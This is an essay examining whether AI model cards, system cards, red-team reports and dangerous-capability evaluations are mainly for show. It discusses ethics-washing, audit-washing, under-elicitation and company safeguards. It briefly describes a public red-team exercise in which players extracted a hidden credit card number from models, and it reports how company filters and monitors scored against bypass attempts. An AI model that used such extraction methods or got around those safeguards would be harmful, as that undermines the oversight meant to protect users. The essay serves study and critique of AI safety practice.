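# Are AI Model Cards, Red-Team Reports and Safety Evaluations Only for Show?

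## Model cards, red-team reports and the charge of washing

AI companies publish documents about their models, usually on the day of release, that cover what a model is for, how it scored on tests, how testers made it misbehave and what the company did about it. Researchers invented the main formats between 2018 and 2022 as voluntary good practice, and the large AI companies adopted them. Critics charge that the documents mostly serve the companies' reputations and don't affect whether a model is released. They usually call this "washing", after greenwashing, the practice of looking more environmentally friendly than one is.

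### The documents

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first of these formats, which was for data. It proposed that whoever makes a dataset for machine learning should answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which tasks it does not suit. Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet is mainly for the engineers and researchers deciding whether to use the data. Gebru and colleagues hoped that creators would reflect on their choices while they could still change them, and that users would stop picking unsuitable data. They added that a datasheet does not serve as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains, and they listed as one of its benefits that creators could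 distinguish themselves as people who care about transparency.

They also tried their questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to skip the questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the authors spread them through the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they replaced questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance with factual ones. So from early on, the authors were adapting the format to what companies would agree to fill in.

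A model card is a short structured document stating a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) asked developers for one to two pages. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and two of them, Mitchell and Gebru, later left after a public dispute with the company. The paper's main demand was that developers break down test scores by group, and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide serious failures. In the sample card for a smile detector, the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other sample card covered a toxic-comment classifier. Its first version performed poorly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did better. The authors thought that routine cards might help teams catch such problems earlier. They intended the cards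 for other developers, buyers, policymakers, and people affected by a model who might use the card to seek redress.

Near the end of that paper, the authors made two points relevant to most of the later criticism. First, they intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. They therefore assumed that someone had already made a sound decision about release. Second, they wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators. They doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

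"System card" originally had a narrower meaning than it has now. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, proposed an overview of how the components of a machine-learning product interact and what data they use. Meta presented the idea in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) as a way to help everyday users who were puzzled by its ranking and recommendations. OpenAI used the same name for its report on the image generator DALL·E 2, and that usage became standard. A system card is now the longer report a company publishes with a release, covering the model, its safeguards and its safety tests. Company staff write it for customers, researchers, journalists and officials. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) has a typical abstract, which says the company shares the work it did to prepare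 the model for deployment, including outside testing, evaluations of key risks and mitigations. The company has normally decided to deploy before anyone outside reads the report.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A red-team report describes the findings, often as a chapter of the system card. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the practice from Cold War military exercises, in which a red team played the enemy, through cybersecurity to AI. The testers are company staff or outside experts. They report first to the developers, who can fix weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them, and the public gets a summary. CSET points out that people in AI don't agree on what the word means, and that it can cover anything from typing trick prompts to trying to steal the model itself. It adds that a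 red-teamed model is not necessarily safe. OpenAI similarly cautions in the DALL·E 3 card that red-teaming is not a comprehensive assessment of all possible risks.

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teamers improvise, while evaluators try to run the same test on each new model so that they can compare the scores. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Company teams run many of them, sometimes with outside specialists or government institutes, and report the results in the system card. The hope was that these evaluations would give developers and governments early warning.

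That hope led to another kind of document, the safety framework, in which a company publishes which capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A threshold is a capability level at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or halt. Datasheets and model cards leave the response to their readers, while a safety framework states in advance how the company itself will respond to a test result.

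### Where the two "washing" terms came from

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake and saved on laundry. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner criticized governments as much as companies, arguing that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to ethics as the easier option. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

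The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who took up the term in 2019, sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, he and a colleague were asked to draft red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether, such as state scoring of citizens. Industry representatives, who with their lobby associations held half the seats, successfully pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. Two academics in the group prompted another cut when they threatened to withdraw over a passage on long-term risks, which was then reduced to a footnote. Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to mean engaging in ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent legislation. In the extracts from his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls such debates "elegant public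 decorations" for an investment strategy. He also calls the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject, so his complaint was not only about their quality.

Luciano Floridi, one of the two academics, thought the guidelines were a significant improvement. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, made the comparison with greenwashing explicit and separated two kinds of misconduct. "Ethics bluewashing" is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to appear more ethical than one is. "Ethics lobbying" is using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation. The common term "ethics-washing" covers both, and means displaying ethical effort to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against the opposite error of dismissing ethics altogether because companies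 misuse the word.

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI came up with a similar term, "safetywashing", on their own forums. Adam Scholl's post *Safetywashing* (2022) opens with the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve it owns in California and many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as AI safety attracted money and attention, more people would misleadingly present their projects as safety work. He cited a start-up that described training models to operate every kind of software as the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter replied that people in AI ethics had been using the word since 2018, though Scholl had searched before writing and found little. Another forum post, in January 2023, extended the charge to companies that publicise a safety team but give it little power.

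Safety-washing is the equivalent of greenwashing for safety claims, and it includes presenting general capability gains as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility for benchmarks. The comparison with greenwashing is weaker than it looks because inspectors can measure a refinery's emissions, whereas researchers disagree about what makes an AI system safe, and the accusation can turn into a complaint that someone is working on the wrong risk.

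### Three claims inside one charge

People who make the charge tend to treat three claims as one: that the documents mislead readers, that they do not affect release decisions, and that companies made them to avoid stronger rules. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

To show that a document misleads, a critic has to compare it with what the company knew. That takes test records, discarded results and the exact conditions of each test, which outsiders seldom have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The fact that few falsehoods have been exposed is therefore only weak evidence that companies are honest.

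The documents affect releases if the company would have acted differently had the results been different. The most useful cases are therefore ones where testers found something bad and the company then delayed, changed the model or shipped on schedule. Fixes made during testing are some evidence of influence. But if the launch was never in doubt, a fix suggests that testing improved the product and gives little indication of whether a worse result could have stopped the release.

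The claim that companies publish these documents to avoid rules is about motive, so testing it requires lobbying records, internal messages and a comparison of when companies made voluntary promises with when laws were proposed. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed definitions of ethics-washing, some based on intentions and others on behaviour, and chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. That choice is sensible for an assessor, but it leaves the question of motive open. The accusation does not fit the inventors of model cards well, since they asked for outside audits themselves. Companies that adopted the format later may have had other reasons, and voluntary documents could slow legislation even if nobody planned it.

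### Decoupling, and what would make a finding binding

A system card can accurately report a test that had no influence on the release. Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and its red team finds that the assistant gives a wrong dose for children in 6 of 100 test questions. The company launches on the date it had already announced. Its system card reports the 6 errors, describes the test fairly and advises parents to ask a pharmacist. If the red team had found 1 error, or 20, the company would have launched on the same day and changed only the number in the card. Publishing the card could still have a real effect, because a hospital that read it might decide against buying the assistant.

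Sociologists of organisations call this decoupling, meaning a gap between the procedures an organisation displays and the decisions it makes. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977. Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Biddle and colleagues discuss an outside council that Google announced in March 2019 to advise on its AI principles, and dissolved nine days later after objections to its membership. The members would have been unpaid and met four times a year, and Google's research teams would have been free to ignore their recommendations. Biddle and colleagues argue that even an ethics office full of thoughtful people is merely symbolic if the organisation could abolish it without disrupting its main work. They suggest that investigators find out whether the office can refuse a project and whether it ever has. Investigators can likewise check whether a test result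 can stop a project and whether one ever has. Biddle and colleagues also describe partial decoupling, in which an organisation follows its review procedure except when it faces a pressing deadline.

A finding is binding when it obliges someone to act, an outsider can check whether they did, and failing to act has consequences for them. For the medicines assistant, that might mean a rule against launching with more than 2 errors in 100, an inspector with access to the test logs, and a fine for breaking the rule. Without the rule, nobody has to respond to the 6 errors. If no inspector could see the logs, the company could swap in easier questions until the assistant passed. And if breaking the rule has no consequences, the company may well break it when a rival is about to launch. The consequences need not be legal. Losing customers or staff might be enough, if the company could be sure it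 would happen.

The early critics asked for much of this. Wagner wanted any serious ethical commitment to come with independent outside oversight and a transparent account of why decisions were made. Metzinger wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". Klöver and Fanta note that a company that violated the European guidelines faced no legal consequences. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more will not be enough to allow proper checking, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

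The industries that Gebru and colleagues used as models had outside bodies that set tests or reviewed evidence, to differing degrees. International standards specify tests for electronic components, which also come with datasheets. In American medicine, a review board and the Food and Drug Administration must examine the evidence on a drug's safety before a clinical trial can start. Machine learning adopted the documentation first, without an equivalent outside body. Safety frameworks are closer to a binding arrangement, since a company that publishes a threshold has at least put an obligation in writing, but the company also chooses the threshold and usually runs the test.

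## The ethics critics' case

Critics from AI ethics object to similar company control over the older documents, but they worry more about who picks the questions than about the answers. They argue that whether to build a face recognition system, who will have to live with it and who may refuse it are questions about power. In their view, a company filling in a voluntary card instead answers questions that its own staff chose and can mostly settle with numbers. The people the system affects take no part. When legislators later ask whether the industry needs rules, the company can point to the card, which probably serves this purpose better if it is accurate.

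### Who chooses the harms

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 outsiders who are supposed to use AI documentation, 13 from civil-society organisations and 6 lawyers who work on AI regulation. Each chose a type of document from a list and thought aloud while reading a completed example, such as Google's model card for face detection or Meta's system card for the Instagram feed.

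One researcher was glad that companies now address unequal error rates, but said many community organisations have a different fear: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." That objection applies to Mitchell and colleagues' main request, scores for each group. If the police already watch a neighbourhood closely, its residents may be worse off once the cameras recognise them as reliably as everyone else, even though the model card would record an improvement.

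Another participant noticed that Meta's card gave only some of the rules by which Instagram selects posts, and suspected that the company had picked harmless ones. Others wanted to know who had framed the problem the model was meant to solve, and how much the company paid its data labellers. A lawyer expected companies to publish cards for models that make them look good, and so draw outside researchers away from the troublesome ones. Participants thought company lawyers would resist fuller disclosure because admitting knowledge of a harm can create liability. One attorney who read Microsoft's notes on a tool that detects sentiment in text thought its limitations were so serious that there was little use in listing them if the company was selling the tool anyway.

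These are informed suspicions. Kawakami and colleagues did not measure whether companies publish more cards for their safer models. They did the study at Microsoft, and some people they approached refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the harshest critics are probably missing. The participants had complaints about the documents but still considered them a valuable contribution.

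For *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Widder interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023 and often asked which parts of their work felt like a chore. The most common answer was release paperwork, which often included model cards. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps for one product, and her colleagues left them to her from then on. Another engineer was bothered that filling in a card was "subjective", since a colleague might answer differently. His team wrote software to calculate the answers, and he was no longer sure that the card needed a person. Widder points out that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted standard cards so that people in different institutions could ask questions about a model, but software that fills in the card leaves little to discuss.

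He argues more broadly that the more companies treat such numbers as ethics, the less they count anyone's experience. A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality asked her team to let users change the skin colour of the hands they see. She first cited papers suggesting that inclusive products keep their users. When that failed, she said that the white hands did not match her own. Her team told her that nobody had asked for the feature, and made the hands grey. The story is telling, but it concerns a product feature, and a company that had never heard of model cards could have dismissed her request just as easily. The interviews support the claim that companies treat cards as low-status work, but they do not show that cards made companies less willing to listen.

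### Red-teaming and social harms

The company's choice of questions also shapes red-teaming. The company starts from its own predictions about what the model will do in the world. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, those predictions determine who joins the red team and which scenarios they try.

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a brief for the research institute Data & Society, draws on a public exercise at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023. More than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns trying to make eight companies' language models fail in 21 set challenges. In the most popular challenge, players tried to extract a hidden credit card number, and more than a thousand of their submissions succeeded. Across all the challenges, judges accepted about half of the submissions.

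Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming works when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw. A leaked credit card number is clearly a flaw, but people dispute what makes an output "fair", so testers can't settle that question by producing an example. Some harms also don't appear in any output. Suppose most landlords in a city use the same tenant-screening model, and it marks down anyone with an old eviction. Each answer might be accurate and polite, and a red team could prompt the model for weeks without finding anything wrong, while most of the city's landlords turn away several thousand people.

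The organisers had also fixed the challenges in advance, so players could not report kinds of problems the organisers had not anticipated. Some participants doubted that this was red-teaming. Friedler and colleagues still think the method is useful, but they want companies to combine it with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation, and to have staff and money ready to fix problems before testing begins.

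Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, followed this up with 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They observed that the public gets to test systems only after a company has built them, too late to affect the decision to build. They also compared AI red teams with older military and security red teams, which examine the routines and human habits around a system because failures often start there. AI red teams mostly type prompts, so they are unlikely to notice, for example, that a launch date left no time for repairs. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly reports that practitioners who build test sets tend to leave the context and the particular user out of their idea of risk.

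This criticism depends the least on anyone's motives, because it follows from how the method works. It is also limited, since a company that admits the problem, as OpenAI did in its DALL·E 3 card, is not guilty of washing. The charge applies when a company offers red-teaming as evidence that a product is good for society. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) describes developers doing something close to that. They champion the practice as proof of public responsibility, while the public knows little about who does the work or what values guide it.

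### The people who own ethics

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called the employees who carry out this work "ethics owners", after the corporate habit of saying that an employee "owns" a project. The researchers interviewed 17 people, most of whom had ethics in their job description, at large technology companies with offices in California, and attended their meetings and workshops.

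The ethics owners had broad responsibility but little power. Their colleagues earned good performance reviews through revenue, launches and clicks, and at nearly every meeting the ethics owners discussed how to get some measure of ethics into those reviews. They were unsure which executive to report to. A senior research leader explained that engineers who see a review process as a roadblock that adds no value will skip it "because they don't have to". An executive worried that following rules that didn't really exist would put the company at a disadvantage.

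Metcalf and colleagues think ethics owners adapt to these conditions by offering what engineers already like, such as checklists and software packages. A completed checklist can make the ethical work seem finished. They compare this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, in which NASA staff followed their risk procedures carefully and, over the years, came to accept evidence of danger as normal.

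The study is small and predates ChatGPT. Its authors also recognise a gap in their evidence, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. An ethics owner who quietly stopped a bad product would leave no public trace. Failures become public more easily, as when staff at Google and Microsoft warned against chatbot releases that went ahead.

The best-known conflict between a company and its ethics staff involved the inventors of the documents. Timnit Gebru, first author of the datasheets paper, and Margaret Mitchell, first author of the model cards paper, together led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they worked with others on a paper about the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She replied that she would leave at a later date unless the company met certain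 conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. She also criticised the company on an internal mailing list. In December Google ended her employment with immediate effect.

Gebru and Widder both say that Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

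Even by Google's account, the two women had little protection once they clashed with management, although they had led the ethics team and invented a format that the company advertised. Widder notes that Google promoted model cards in a prominent blog post, and that he could find no such post about the language-model paper. The company welcomed a reporting format but objected to a paper questioning the direction of its research. Outsiders can infer something from this about how freely Google's ethics researchers could publish, but very little about the cards, because neither dismissal was over a card and neither gives any reason to think that Google put false results in one.

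Biddle and colleagues use a 1971 theory of power in organisations to explain how an outsider could tell whether an ethics team matters. Under this theory, an office has power if it meets three conditions. It must handle uncertainties that matter to the company, such as how regulators or users will react to a product. Its expertise must be hard for the company to get elsewhere. It must also be central, meaning that it is so closely connected with other departments that the company would soon miss it. Several technology companies have advertised an ethics office and later closed it without much visible disruption, which Biddle and colleagues take as evidence that those offices were not central.

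They turned the theory into questions for journalists, auditors and regulators. Does the office issue specific requirements to research teams, and do the teams follow them? How large are its budget and staff compared with those of the teams it oversees? Can former employees criticise the company freely? The last two questions help identify an office that has real power but too few people, or one that managers have co-opted to cover up misconduct.

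Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer questions about them, so a refusal, or a link to marketing material, is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof. They would count detailed, favourable answers as good evidence of a serious ethics office. This is less convincing, because a company with capable communications staff can produce detailed answers about almost anything. Records of projects that the office refused would be much stronger evidence.

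These critics argue that an ethics office gets its power from pressure the company cannot ignore, whether from customers, governments, investors or employees who are hard to replace. If they are right, giving an ethics team more forms to fill in will not by itself make it powerful.

### Audits as a seal of approval

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warned in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that an outside audit, the obvious remedy, can make matters worse. They use "audit-washing" to mean claiming credit for an audit that was inadequate or had no clear standard. A buyer who hears that a product passed a poor audit may stop asking questions.

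Their clearest example is HireVue, which sells AI tools for hiring. It advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics then questioned how independent the auditors were and how much of the product they had examined. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. New York City has since required bias audits of hiring tools, but HireVue's audit was voluntary, and the company could decide how to present it.

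Goodman and Tréhu also discuss the privacy assessments that American regulators demand from companies after violations. These are weaker than audits because the assessor measures a company against its own goals. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which indicated that it may have broken wiretapping law. The assessment may have been correct as a measure of Google against its own goals. A company that tests a model against its own thresholds could end up in the same position.

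Facebook's civil rights audit is a less clear-cut example. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned it in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their scathing 89-page report of July 2020, they called the decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. Goodman and Tréhu treat this as showing the risk of audit-washing. But audit-washing is meant to improve a company's reputation, and this report gave Facebook terrible headlines. Murphy also later wrote that the audit had produced important, tangible results. It looks more like decoupling, because the findings were honest but Facebook was free to ignore them.

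### Intent, effect or risk

Some critics say that washing is already happening and is not just a risk. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, reached that conclusion about OpenAI by studying its vocabulary. They collected the company's research publications and 424 articles published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They tracked 75 concepts by year, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

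Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics", "ethical" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", 7 used an ethics word in the text. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone, and "risk" 386 times. Ethics words were more common in the research publications, where 31 of 180 contained one. Two of the three publications that used them most had co-authors from outside the company.

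Wilfley and colleagues argue that this vocabulary favours technical staff and compliance experts and sidelines social scientists and affected communities. That may well be true, but word counts are weak evidence for it. OpenAI could discuss discrimination at length without using the word "ethics". The yearly counts are raw totals, so some of the growth in "safety" may reflect more publishing. "Policy" had an early peak in 2017 and 2018 because in reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions.

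The conclusion about ethics-washing also fits poorly with the definition that Biddle and colleagues use, which requires a company to advertise its ethics. OpenAI hardly used the word "ethics", but it did advertise safety, so the relevant question is whether it acted as safely as it claimed. Wilfley and colleagues did not examine conduct, and they recommend that later researchers compare such statements with practice.

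There is better evidence that some people in the industry wanted to avoid regulation. Metcalf and colleagues wrote that people at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. An attorney told Kawakami and colleagues that companies use their documents to "head off stronger regulation", though the attorney qualified this with "perhaps". These accounts make the motive plausible for the industry in general, but they don't establish why any particular company published a card. Metcalf and colleagues also say they have no reason to doubt that the people they met were trying to do good work.

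If companies hoped that these documents would prevent regulation, they were at least partly disappointed. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose their adversarial testing, as Singh and colleagues note, and regulators have begun to use documents like model cards as compliance tools. Critics could reply that this is what they feared, because legislators adopted forms that companies had designed when they might instead have banned some uses or given affected people a veto. That may be true, but showing it would require finding a proposal that legislators weakened because companies could point to their model cards, and none of these researchers looked for one. The nearest documented case is the removal of "red lines" from the European ethics guidelines, but industry representatives sat in that drafting group and got their way without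 needing model cards.

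## The safety critics' case

AI safety critics worry about catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer control. The large companies do test for these dangers, so safety critics have less reason than ethics critics to complain about what the companies test for. They complain instead that the tests make these dangers look under control. The same company picks the tests, runs most of them, decides what the scores mean and decides whether to release the model. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, while Google DeepMind relies on its own councils. An official who sees many pages of measurements in a system card may assume that somebody has shown the model to be safe.

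Some critics think testing could add to the danger. One commenter in the forum discussion *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies* argued that this approach pushes AI systems towards seeming less dangerous until they are too capable or too widespread for anyone to respond. If so, a weak test could be worse than none, because without a test people would at least know that the systems hadn't been checked.

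### What the companies' reports left out

The most detailed version of the complaint comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by early June 2025. The companies said their evaluations showed that most of their models lacked dangerous capabilities. He found that they rarely explained how the results supported that conclusion, even though many of the scores looked high.

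Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison, and did not say what result would have changed this conclusion. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons. In its report on the previous Sonnet model, Anthropic had written that one set of biology tests had become too easy to rule anything out, but it did not repeat this warning in the new report.

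OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, its report on two models released in April 2025, shows the problem most clearly. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model that can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats reaches the "High" threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The system card describes four biological tests. OpenAI also ran these tests on "helpful-only" versions of the models, trained to answer even dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities.

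| Test | What it asked | Human comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form questions | Written answers on five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release | None stated | Helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments | Average of 40% | Every model scored higher, including the older GPT-4o |
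| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions on fixing errors planted in published lab procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs: median 42%, consensus 54% | All scored below the consensus, and only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the median |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to people who have done the work | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | All scored below the consensus, but o3 and o4-mini beat 63% |

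OpenAI said the first test was close to saturation, meaning the test was becoming too easy to show differences between models. The versions OpenAI planned to launch refused every question about operational planning. Stein-Perlman wrote that the models matched or substantially outperformed experts on the other three tests. That claim is too broad, because nearly all the models did worse than the median scientist on ProtocolQA.

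OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which it considered a limited risk because such experts already know a lot. It also wrote that several evaluations showed the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model had reached the High threshold.

None of the four tests involved a novice, and OpenAI did not say what score would indicate that a novice could get past the difficult stages. It could have written that it would treat a model as High once it beat the expert consensus on both ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test. Readers could then have seen that o3 fell short of the experts' scores of 54% and 80%, and argued about whether those were sensible cutoffs. Without such a rule, a reader who thought that o3 had already crossed the High threshold could cite the same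 table as OpenAI did. Outside evidence also supported that view. In a later post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

Four days after Stein-Perlman's analysis, Anson Ho and Arden Berg published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) for the research institute Epoch AI. They examined the same kind of evidence from eight companies and were less inclined to read it as a sign of danger. They pointed out that ProtocolQA asks a model to find planted errors, although a real attacker could just look up the correct procedure. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether someone has the manual skill or the laboratory to do the experiment. So high scores don't prove that an amateur could make a weapon. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave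 no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to do this, but that nobody could rule it out either.

Ho and Berg agreed with Stein-Perlman that the companies explained too little. In one Anthropic trial, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. Stein-Perlman called this threshold absurd. Ho and Berg allowed that it could make sense if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic had not said whether it did. They thought companies might have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full description could help an attacker. The range of possible scores is unlikely to be such a detail.

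### Under-elicitation

Stein-Perlman's other main complaint was that the scores were often too low. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by giving it suitable tools and instructions, letting it reason at length, or allowing it to try again. A company that under-elicits, testing a model with less help than real users would give it, may place the model below a threshold that it would cross with a patient user.

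Meta had published low scores for its models on a set of hacking tests and inferred that the models were far from dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests, letting a model reason step by step and use tools. On one group of tests, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but he argued that Meta could not have known this from its own results.

A similar gap appeared on part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks built by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. But METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, about twice Anthropic's score for the newer model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that weaker elicitation caused the difference and said that Anthropic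 should have explained it.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. Companies don't handle this consistently. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a table of what each company disclosed, shows that OpenAI counts a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, but often allows only one attempt on tests of AI self-improvement.

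The right number depends on the task. A hacker can tell when an attack has worked, so repeated attempts are realistic. A novice in biology who gets ten different answers may not know which one to trust, so for that user a score based on the best of ten would be too high.

OpenAI acknowledged that its results were a lower bound and that better elicitation could substantially increase performance on its hacking challenges. That is honest, but it makes the conclusion harder to defend, since a lower bound can't show that a model is below a threshold unless the company also estimates how much higher the model's true capability might be. Stein-Perlman described his examples as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that under-elicitation happened at several companies and could be severe, but outsiders couldn't tell how common it was.

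### How later reports changed

The models in that analysis are now several generations old, and the companies' main claim about biology changed within months. Anthropic changed its position first, in May 2025, shortly before Stein-Perlman published. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and it turned on stronger safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and Google DeepMind and xAI followed in August.

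By the end of that month, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reported that all four companies accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies now argued that the models were safe because filters blocked dangerous answers and security measures kept criminals from stealing the models. Once a company accepts that its model might be dangerous, under-elicitation matters less, and the dispute is about whether the safeguards work.

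Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were hard to get around. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported that its training prevented bad answers to 88% of the inputs in one test set and 97% in another, and that a separate monitor scored 84% on a third. He still doubted that these defences would stop a persistent user. Google DeepMind's report had almost no information about its safeguards, and he considered xAI's security claims very implausible.

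ChatGPT Agent also scored about the same as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had put o3 below the High threshold in April, and in July it treated ChatGPT Agent as possibly above it. OpenAI may have had good reasons, because a system that can act on a computer perhaps deserves more caution than a chatbot with the same scores. But if similar scores can lead to opposite classifications, the result depends mostly on the company's judgement, as the critics said.

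In June, Stein-Perlman had written that he did not expect test results to affect safeguards or releases much in practice. The new safeguards count against his prediction about safeguards, but they are weaker evidence about releases, because all four companies released their models.

Outsiders have begun to examine the reasoning as well as the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues had written the checklist after consulting governments, academics, civil society and the companies themselves. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, the organization's work in 2026 included reviewing developers' own risk assessments and testing new models in partnership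 with their developers.

### Campos and the missing risk tolerance

Even if OpenAI had shown exactly how much o3 would help a novice, someone would still have to decide how much help was too much. Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, raised this objection to the first safety frameworks in October 2023.

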